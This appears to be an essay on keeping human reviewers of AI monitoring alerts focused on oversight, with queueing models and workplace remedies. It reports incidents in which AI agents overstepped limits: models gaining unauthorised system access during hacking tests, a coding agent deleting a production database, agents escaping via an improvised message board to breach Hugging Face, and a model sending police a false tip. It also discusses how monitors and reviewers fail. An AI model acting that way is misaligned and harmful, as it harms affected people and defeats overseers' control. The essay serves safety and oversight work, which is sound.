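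Anthropic didn't explain why the reviewers wrongly dismissed these flags or what other work they had. The reviewers may have had too many flags to examine properly, they may have seen so many false alarms that they expected another, or the flawed environments may have been hard to recognise. Anthropic admitted that the system was under strain, which makes the first explanation plausible, but it didn't connect the strain to the dismissed flags.

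During the freeze, Anthropic also asked the people who had built the environments to test and fix them. They knew the environments best, but they were checking their own work, so Anthropic required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before it went back into training.

### Investigators, analysts and testers

Some staff look for failures after they happen. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) but left out some that it should have included. As a result, a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

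Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review, which Claude carried out. At one minute per transcript, a person would have needed about 153,000 hours, or some 85 working years, to read them. Using only people for a review of that size would be impractical, so human investigators depend heavily on which transcripts the software flags.

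An investigator in August can't stop something that happened in January, but they can warn the people affected and get the next test changed.

Investigators may also have more writing to do. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of a similar effort to publish more often. Reporting a failure is part of a safety role, but preparing a public account weeks later doesn't help anyone catch failures as they happen. If the same few people do both, publishing will take time from reviewing. The reports are valuable to outsiders and probably worth the lost reviewing time, though it would be better for the companies to hire people to write them.

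Misuse analysts watch customers instead of models. They look for people using a model for fraud, hacking or other harm, and they can get an account banned. A ban takes effect at once, but finding all the accounts involved can be slow. In September 2025 Anthropic took about ten days to map a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and banned accounts as it identified them.

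Job advertisements suggest that these analysts do more than review cases. In 2025 Anthropic advertised posts for enforcement analysts that combined reviewing flagged content with designing review systems, improving policies and taking on-call shifts. Designing a better review system may prevent far more misuse than closing another twenty cases, but it is still strictly a side task, because analysts don't catch current cases while doing it. The advertisements listed these duties from the start, so these are combined posts and not evidence of drift.

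Testers examine a model before release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a safety document published with the model, describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation before internal use. This gives the test real power, because the company's own staff have to wait for it before using the model. But a tester who finds a problem normally passes the evidence to someone more senior, who decides what to do.

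### Who approves a release?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing severe risks, created the post of responsible scaling officer in 2023. Under the versions in force in 2025, this officer and the chief executive had to approve the release of a model that might need stronger safeguards. The officer can therefore stop an entire release, but decides by reading evidence over days or weeks rather than by reacting to an alarm.

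Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Officer was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was also chief technology officer. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and already chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024. Both men had major roles in building the models whose risks they were responsible for judging.

At Anthropic, the chief science officer also approves the release of models from his own research organisation. The post combined both roles from the beginning, and Anthropic announced it openly. The worry is a conflict of interest more than a shortage of time. The EU bars data protection officers from taking on other duties that create such a conflict. That rule doesn't apply here, but this arrangement would have trouble meeting it.

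A serious argument for the arrangement is that a co-founder understands the models and can say no to colleagues without fearing for his job. A separate officer three levels down might be ignored, as some dedicated advisers in nuclear control rooms were. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive is also involved and the board is informed. But the chief executive wants to release models too, so the board would have to be willing to challenge both of them.

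OpenAI's head of preparedness has a less powerful post with a much less stable history. The holder leads work on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons:

- Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team from 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning.
- Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng took over. Weng left the company a few months later.
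- Candela became OpenAI's head of recruiting in July 2025.
- OpenAI advertised the post that December, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

Two heads of the team moved to other work inside the company within about a year. The post itself did not change, but frequent turnover can weaken a post much as a change in its duties can. Each new head has to learn which warnings colleagues have already raised and which promises were made in reply.

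The role advertised in December was to run tests of dangerous capabilities, coordinate safeguards and make sure the results informed decisions about releases. These duties all concern safety and fit together well, but they mean that the person who coordinates the safeguards also helps judge whether they are good enough.

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A board committee can delay a release. Zico Kolter, its chair from 2024, also headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. That outside job limits the hours he can give the committee, but it makes him less dependent on OpenAI than an executive would be.

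Google DeepMind also relied on senior people with other jobs. In 2025 its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired the council that reviews its work for safety and responsibility, and its co-founder and chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg, led a separate council on the risks of very capable AI.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Neither of its two announcements names the person who ordered this, so they don't show whether the head of preparedness could have done it alone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If the company adopts this, whoever accepts the documents will be able to hold up training as well as release, and reading them properly will be a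 substantial job in itself.

### Moves between safety and other work

OpenAI has broken up several safety teams since 2024. The best known, Superalignment, worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company said it was spreading the work across its research teams. Leike said safety had been losing out to products.

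That October OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, and moved its members elsewhere. In early 2026 it did the same with Mission Alignment, a small team meant to explain and promote the company's mission. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist.

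In late 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building its generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to support responsible development there.

None of this is role drift, because the companies made these decisions openly and most of the people affected were researchers or advisers who had never watched a running system or approved a release. Spreading them across other teams may even help, because a safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can influence it earlier. The NRC made a similar argument for giving the nuclear adviser's job to a member of the operating crew.

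The greater risk comes after safety staff move to a product team. Their manager then asks about the product instead of safety, and they could slowly stop doing safety work without anyone making another decision. This is an inference from how such jobs work, and nobody has published evidence on what the transferred staff now do.

In April 2026 Anthropic moved people in the other direction, redirecting about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic set criteria for each team to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

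This is good evidence that a company can put safety ahead of products when its leaders decide to. It also shows that a large temporary workforce doesn't protect an area that nobody has the job of watching. Anthropic later wrote that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents it disclosed in July took place.

### When moderation becomes labelling

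Labelling means attaching categories to examples so that software can learn from them. It is the side task AI reviewers seem most likely to take on, because their ordinary decisions are already labels. A reviewer who marks an alert as false creates an example that could help the classifier that raised it avoid the same mistake.

Social media companies have used moderators' decisions as training data for years. Facebook, for instance, has described how its reviewers' decisions help train its detection software. This needn't take any time from moderation, because the click that removes a violent video also produces a label. Labelling competes with moderation only when an employer asks for extra details on each case, or gives moderators old posts to sort while new ones wait. Tagging is different for a test driver, who has to look away from the road to do it.

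In 2025 TikTok planned to close a trust and safety team of about 150 people in Berlin and rely more on AI and outside contractors. Staff went on strike that July with the support of the union ver.di, which argued that the moderators' labelling had helped to train the systems that were to replace them. TikTok said it wanted to work more efficiently. The dispute is a case of a company openly abolishing safety posts, but it doesn't show that labelling had made the moderators worse at their work beforehand.

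Staff at the outsourcing company Sama in Nairobi moderated posts for Facebook, and from late 2021 others labelled descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI, which wanted a filter for its models. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating and concentrate on labelling images and video for AI. Many of its moderators lost their jobs, so this was more a change in the company's business than in the moderators' duties.

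These cases show that safety decisions become training data and that the resulting software can threaten the jobs of the people who made those decisions. They are much weaker evidence that labelling displaces the safety work itself, and none of them shows moderators gradually becoming labellers while keeping the same title.

AI companies face a further problem if they train classifiers on their reviewers' decisions. If a hurried reviewer dismisses a correct alert and the company uses that decision as a label, the classifier learns that similar behaviour is harmless and may stop flagging it. Later reviewers will see fewer such alerts, which will look like an improvement. Anthropic reported that reviewers had wrongly dismissed flags and that it wanted its systems to become more precise, but it did not report that one had affected the other.

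### What outsiders cannot see

AI companies publish far more about their monitoring software than about the people who work with it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it covers, but gave no comparable figure for staff. By November 2026 the company was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Wider coverage will produce more alerts unless the software also gets better at dismissing harmless ones, and outsiders can't tell whether the number of reviewers has kept pace.

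To find role drift, an outsider would need to compare what reviewers did in two different years, using job descriptions, rosters, counts of alerts per person and records of how reviewers spent their time. It would also help to know whether managers judge reviewers by the cases they close or the labels they produce. The NRC required nuclear plants to answer questions about their advisers and published the results, but no regulator has published a similar survey of AI laboratories.

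Without such records, even a well-documented failure reveals little about staffing. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the model the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the tip.

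The delay shows that detection and reporting were slow, but not that a reviewer was busy labelling data or helping a customer. Anthropic had written in August that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact, so perhaps nobody had looked at this one for weeks. A reviewer might also have seen it and misjudged it, or the company might have needed time to investigate before it called the police, and outsiders can't tell these explanations apart.

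## How could AI companies keep oversight staff on oversight?

An AI company that wants a person to respond quickly to alerts from its monitoring software has to pay for hours in which that person seems to have nothing to do. It can keep other duties out of those hours mostly through ordinary management tools, such as job descriptions, budgets, rosters and checks. No AI company seems to have published a trial of such measures. The closest evidence comes from chemical plants, airport checkpoints and security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers.

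### What idle time buys

Suppose a company's reviewers receive six alerts an hour and take an average of 8 minutes to review each one. The usual model of such a queue treats arrivals as a Poisson process, in which an alert is equally likely at any moment, and review times as exponential, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

A lone reviewer can complete μ = 7.5 reviews an hour, and λ = 6 alerts arrive. She is busy for a share ρ = 6/7.5, or 80 percent, of her time. The average wait before she starts on an alert is

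ρ/(μ − λ) = 0.8/1.5 hours = 32 minutes

She has 12 free minutes in an average hour, but alerts sometimes arrive in clusters, and she can't use the free minutes from a quiet hour in a busy one. About 38 percent of alerts wait more than half an hour.

If two reviewers share the queue, each is busy 40 percent of the time. An alert waits only if both are busy when it arrives, which happens 23 percent of the time. The average wait falls to about 1.5 minutes. But a manager who looks at the timesheets will see that each reviewer has 36 free minutes an hour.

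Now suppose the company fills those minutes with labelling or customer tickets that a reviewer has to finish before she can pick up an alert. In this table, reviewers with side tasks start a new one whenever no alert is waiting:

| Average length of a side task | Average wait if both reviewers have side tasks | Average wait if only one does |
|---|---|---|
| No side tasks | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
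| 5 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 19 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 35 minutes | 11 minutes |

Two reviewers with hour-long side tasks respond more slowly than one reviewer with none. The figures assume that side tasks vary in length as randomly as reviews do, and tasks of a fixed length would cause shorter waits. Keeping one reviewer free at all times prevents most of the added delay, so it is a good rule for a company that can't keep both free.

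Security operations centres tend to run with little slack. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models one, drawing partly on discussions with managers at the US Army Research Laboratory. Its analysts spend 80 percent of their time on alerts, and managers usually set the flow of alerts close to what the analysts can handle in that time, because a lower flow would leave them idle. In normal operation, the model has about 1,175 alerts in the queue, and an average of an hour to deal with an alert is considered acceptable.

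An hour's wait would be far too long for some AI agents. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Even the 1.5-minute wait is ten times as long as that. Adding reviewers can't prevent such a failure. The company has to limit the agent's access or have software block the action until a person approves it.

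People are more useful against slower failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents took just under 13 hours to go from compromising one machine to having administrative access across several clusters, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). If someone had received an alert at the start and acted on it, even a 35-minute wait would have left most of that time to stop them. A company therefore needs to estimate how fast each kind of harm can happen before deciding how many reviewers to employ.

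### What may fill the gaps

A written charter for each oversight role could list what its holder must do, what she may do between alerts, and what nobody may ask of her. For an alert reviewer, it might permit studying recent incidents and practising on old cases, and bar labelling quotas, customer tickets and testing features for a launch. Like the sterile cockpit rule for pilots, the charter should bind the people who assign work as well as the role's holder.

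For borderline tasks, a company could borrow a test from the chemical industry. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) sets out a method for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which was worried that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams. Assessors compare the longest time an operator may be away from the control room with the shortest time in which a situation could become unrecoverable. They also ask how an alarm would reach the operator while she is away. An AI company could compare the length of a reviewer's longest uninterruptible side task with the shortest time in which a serious harm she is there to stop could occur.

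A charter is easy to write, but it means colleagues can no longer borrow a reviewer on a quiet afternoon, so someone else has to do the labelling. In the example, the two reviewers have 72 free minutes an hour between them. Moving all the work that would fill that time to a separate post takes about 1.2 extra people for every hour of cover. The extra staff may well be worth it to keep the wait at 1.5 minutes instead of 35.

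Reviewers create labels simply by deciding cases, and only annotation beyond that needs to be a separate job. The separation will fail if managers lend reviewers to the labelling team whenever it falls behind, so that team needs enough staff of its own.

Other duties are much less of a problem if reviewers can drop them at once. In *Two Can Play That Game*, analysts spend the remaining 20 percent of their time writing reports, training, and creating signatures (the patterns that detection software looks for). When alerts surge, managers first shift this time to handling alerts, which raises the analysts' capacity by a quarter. If that isn't enough, the managers help with the backlog themselves and then call in extra staff.

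Staff may be allowed to drop a task when an alert arrives but still be held to its deadline. A reviewer who must deliver a report by five o'clock has a reason to finish her paragraph before she looks at the alert. Companies can check for this by asking what happens to someone who misses a deadline because of an alert. Tasks can also be dropped too often. If a team drops its training every week, it has too few people and no real reserve.

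### Treating a new duty as a safety change

Side tasks usually arrive one at a time, each too small to seem worth a meeting. Brabazon and Conlin propose a procedure for reviewing staffing changes before they happen:

- assess the current arrangements to get an up-to-date baseline
- assess the proposed change, and revise it until the result is at least as good as the baseline
- assess the arrangements again within six months of the change

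The procedure covers any change that could alter the assessment, not only job cuts. HSE's *Human factors* guidance notes that staffing changes often go by names such as "multi-skilling", which can mean giving one person parts of several jobs. At an AI company, asking each reviewer to label fifty cases a shift would trigger the procedure, even if the number of reviewers stayed the same.

For the first part of the full assessment, Brabazon and Conlin recommend five to ten people, including experienced and inexperienced operators, in sessions of up to three hours. One session could therefore use 30 hours of staff time, which is too much for a request to cover the phone over lunch. A sensible compromise would be a short form for any duty that recurs each week, which would at least put all the small requests in one place, and a full assessment when such duties reach, say, 5 percent of a reviewer's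 time.

The method also depends on judgement. At an industry seminar, one participant called it "very subjective and dependent on the auditor", and several wanted a score. Brabazon and Conlin had left scores out because good marks in one area could hide poor ones in another. Their recommendation to use a facilitator who is independent of the operating team and its managers should help.

Three case studies of the method found real weaknesses at chemical sites. That is decent evidence that the method finds problems, but it doesn't show that sites using it have fewer accidents. Six months is a long time at an AI company, where the number of alerts could double in a few weeks, so a rise in alerts should also trigger a new assessment.

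### Someone who can say stop

Free time doesn't help reviewers who can't act on what they see or who decide not to. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move around its network. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, on-call staff investigated and decided that the test did not need to stop.

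OpenAI had an earlier chance to act in late May, when an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). On 5 July an outage on the message board led OpenAI to open a security incident. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening.

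In these accounts, people saw the alerts and misjudged them, or had only some of the information. Nothing in them suggests that side tasks distracted anyone. OpenAI has since said it is centralising and strengthening its incident response. That could help, because a single team would have been more likely to connect the sightings in May and June.

*Ask Me Anything* (2017) explains that in security operations centres, first-tier analysts, who see alerts first, typically have little or no authority to act on them and must pass suspicious cases to someone more senior. Each handover adds a queue. If an alert at an AI company waits 1.5 minutes for a junior reviewer and then 32 minutes for the only person allowed to stop the agent, the company is paying for a fast response but waiting at least 33.5 minutes for it.

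Reviewers should be able to pause an agent first and discuss it afterwards. A product manager could appeal to have the agent restarted, but not to prevent the pause. For this to work, the reviewers' pay, appraisals and budget should come from outside the product teams. Uber made a similar change after the Tempe crash, when it moved its operational safety staff out of the operations department. If a product team pays for the reviewers, it can fill their quiet hours with its own work and present this as saving money.

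Some pauses will be unnecessary, and a separate team may understand an experiment less well than the people running it. The company can reduce this problem by having a project engineer on call to explain what the agent is doing, while the reviewer still makes the decision. The larger risk is that colleagues may come to ignore a separate safety team, as some control room crews ignored their safety advisers. Head office can also cut a protected budget, though with a separate reporting line someone senior has to do so openly.

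### Measuring where the time goes

A company can't tell whether its charter works unless it knows how reviewers spend their time, and it will find few benchmarks. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that no standard method exists for measuring security analysts' effort by task. Available industry figures mostly measure how long someone takes to respond, not how much work the response takes. The paper's economic model therefore relies on practitioners' experience and assumes that 20 percent of the effort on each alert goes to initial sorting, 50 percent to analysis and 30 percent to documentation. *Ask Me Anything* puts sorting alerts at half of an analyst's time and the shift handover at 12.5 percent, or one hour of an eight-hour shift.

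An AI company could measure how its own reviewers spend their time by asking them, at random moments over two weeks, what they are doing. With 200 answers, a finding that side tasks take 20 percent of the time would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points. Each answer takes a few seconds, and reviewers handling an alert can answer later.

Giving documentation to someone else could be worth the effort. If it takes 30 percent of each 8-minute review, the lone reviewer in the example would need only 5.6 minutes per alert without it, and the average wait would fall from 32 minutes to about 7. In practice the gain would be smaller, because she would have to pass on her findings and check the write-up, but even a little paperwork can add a lot to the wait when a reviewer is busy.

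Audits can also backfire. A manager who learns that reviewers are free 60 percent of the time may decide to cut one of them. The company should therefore set a minimum amount of free time in advance and treat dropping below it as the problem. Audit staff should report to the safety side, and the company should keep individual answers out of appraisals, or people will give the answers that look best.

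### Planted alerts

Many airports test baggage screeners with software that projects pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. Almost none of the real bags contain a bomb or a gun, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that when threats are that rare, people become less inclined to report one and so detect fewer. The planted images make threats more frequent, give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and let managers measure performance.

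People can miss far more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported a laboratory experiment in which volunteers searched for tools in artificial baggage images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. They were not professional screeners and nothing was at stake, so the experiment is better evidence that rarity increases misses than of how much it does so at a real checkpoint.

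OpenAI already tests its monitoring software on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. An AI company could send similar cases to its human reviewers without warning, and record how long each reviewer took to start the review, what they decided, and whether pausing the agent worked. To keep a test from stopping real work, the company should use a copy of an agent's session and tell the reviewer it was a test as soon as they have decided.

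Planted alerts take up reviewing time, which matters more when reviewers are busy. One planted alert for every twenty real ones lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 1.7 minutes with two reviewers, and from 32 to 42 minutes with one. If a company can't add planted alerts without unacceptable delays, that is a sign it has too few reviewers.

A few tests per person give only a rough estimate of how well that person detects failures. Someone who catches 18 of 20 planted failures might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. The results are more useful for judging the whole team, or for comparing quiet shifts with shifts on which people had other work. That comparison would supply some of the evidence that laboratory studies of side tasks lack.

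Planted alerts stop working if reviewers can recognise them, and alerts modelled on last year's incidents may look nothing like a real attack. Planted alerts can also teach reviewers to assume that anything alarming is a test. Measuring only speed would be worse, because reviewers can close an alert fastest by dismissing it. The company should score the decision as well as the time, and include harmless cases so that reviewers can't get full marks by stopping everything.

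### Publishing the numbers

A company that publishes its staffing levels gives outsiders a way to notice when reviewers fall behind. The most useful figures would be:

- hours of review time on duty, excluding time on other work
- alerts per reviewer-hour
- the average wait, and the wait that the slowest 5 percent of alerts exceed
- the share of planted failures that reviewers caught

Hours measure oversight staffing better than headcounts, since a company could count fifty engineers who are on call one week in ten as fifty reviewers. Averages can also mislead, because good daytime staffing can hide a night shift covered by one tired person. When a company explains its figures, it could adopt the stricter standard that British nuclear inspectors use. Following ONR's guide *Staffing Levels and Task Organisation*, they consider whether a site has enough qualified people to remain in control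 "under all foreseeable circumstances".

Publishing figures on oversight staffing and alert queues could show attackers when few people are reviewing alerts. Quarterly figures released a few months late would give away little. Companies may also improve their published figures by raising the threshold for an alert, which shortens the queue but makes the system less safe. To catch this, an outside auditor would have to check a sample of the cases the software dismissed.

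### Will anyone want the job?

Critics of dedicated oversight posts expect reviewers to get bored, lose touch with the product and leave. Research on boredom gives some support to the first worry, but two reviewers who share six alerts an hour will each get one about every 20 minutes, so they will regularly have something to review.

Evidence from security operations centres suggests that overload drives people away at least as much as idleness. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) cites estimates that more than 40 percent of centres are understaffed and that 90 percent of alerts are false. It links burnout and departures to long hours, low autonomy and lack of recognition. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) attributes turnover partly to monotonous, high-pressure first-tier work. Authority to stop an agent might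 improve such a job, but extra labelling would presumably make it worse.

Rotating engineers through oversight is a plausible remedy, though neither survey tests it. An engineer could bring recent knowledge of the product to six months of full-time reviewing, then return to product work with some understanding of how the product fails. She should not review her former team's agents, and the safety team should write her appraisal. Otherwise, she may hesitate to pause a project whose manager will decide her next promotion. The company also needs permanent senior reviewers, paid on the same scale as engineers, because a team made up entirely of temporary reviewers would lose what it had learned every six months.

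Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Two seats therefore need at least nine people, and probably ten or eleven to cover leave, sickness and training. Rotating staff adds the cost of training each newcomer. Reviewers can keep up with the product by attending design meetings, provided they do so outside their shifts and the company pays for that time.

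### If software does most of the watching

AI companies will probably use software for even more of their monitoring. This is a good reason to employ fewer reviewers, but it makes each remaining reviewer's attention more valuable.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces alert fatigue to a conflict between detection rules designed to miss nothing and the limited capacity of analysts. Better filtering can ease the fatigue, but software is likely to resolve the easy cases first and leave people with the hard ones. If filtering halves the alerts in the example to three an hour, and the remaining ones take 16 minutes each, a lone reviewer is still busy 80 percent of the time. The average wait doubles to 64 minutes because each case ahead in the queue takes twice as long.

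In security work, the cases that reach people are often hard. *SherAgent* (2026) found that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert, and that hundreds a day still needed manual investigation after software filtering. More than half of those had no precedent. If 200 such alerts arrived a day and took 15 minutes each, keeping the average wait near 1.5 minutes would take four reviewers on duty at all times. Each would be busy 52 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the two-person team, so a larger team can respond as quickly with less slack.

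People also have to check the software, because a model that reviews itself or a similar model may miss the same problems. Three outside researchers had six days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and far too much material to read. Jackson and Ford report that the researchers relied on OpenAI's model Sol for much of the analysis, although Sol had taken part in the activity.

Reading a random sample of the cases that software has dismissed is a good use of a reviewer's free time. It can reveal failures that nobody has noticed, it keeps her familiar with normal behaviour, and she can stop as soon as an alert arrives.

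### When one person may hold two jobs

A company with five employees can't hire ten reviewers and may not need to. If its agents produce one 8-minute alert a day, a dedicated reviewer would be busy for about half of 1 percent of the day. Small firms still have to consider who would respond. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on ensuring safe staffing levels*, written for energy and related industries, covers small businesses as well as large ones. Several small AI companies could also share a review service to get the efficiency of a larger team, though the reviewers would know each company's systems less well.

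A chemical site shows what can go wrong when an operator has other duties besides monitoring. *Assessing the Safety of Process Operation Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and Brabazon, 2001) describes a unit handling toxic substances where one operator per shift watched the control room, ran the plant and loaded tankers a few minutes up the road. He could hear process alarms from anywhere on the plant, but the arrangement failed the assessment in both accident scenarios that the assessors tried. Both kinds of accident had happened there in the previous two years.

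The proposed remedies left the operator's duties combined. An alarm would alert the site's security staff if he failed to acknowledge two warnings, one after 15 seconds and the other after 30. An emergency stop in the control room would save him from running out to the plant. The assessors also suggested considering cameras, automatic valves and a copy of his screens in a nearby control room that was always staffed.

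An AI company can justify giving one engineer both oversight and other duties under similar conditions. The software should freeze a suspicious agent until a person responds, so that a slow response delays the work instead of prolonging the danger. An alert should reach the engineer wherever she is, and go to a named colleague if she doesn't acknowledge it within a minute or so. She must be able to drop her other work without penalty. Someone else should decide on alerts about agents that she built or needs for her own deadline.

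The company should also decide in advance when to split the post between two people. In the queueing model with 8-minute reviews, if a lone reviewer puts alerts ahead of all other work, the average wait is 2 minutes when alerts take up a fifth of her time. The wait reaches 8 minutes when they take up half her time, and rises steeply beyond that. A fifth is a reasonable point to start hiring, because finding and training a second person takes months.

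Some combinations of duties are indefensible at a company of any size. If an agent can do irreversible harm before the engineer can respond, and the software can't hold it back, the company shouldn't run the agent under her supervision. The same applies if one emergency would require her to do both jobs at once, for instance if she must stop a runaway agent and is also the only person who can keep customers' systems running.
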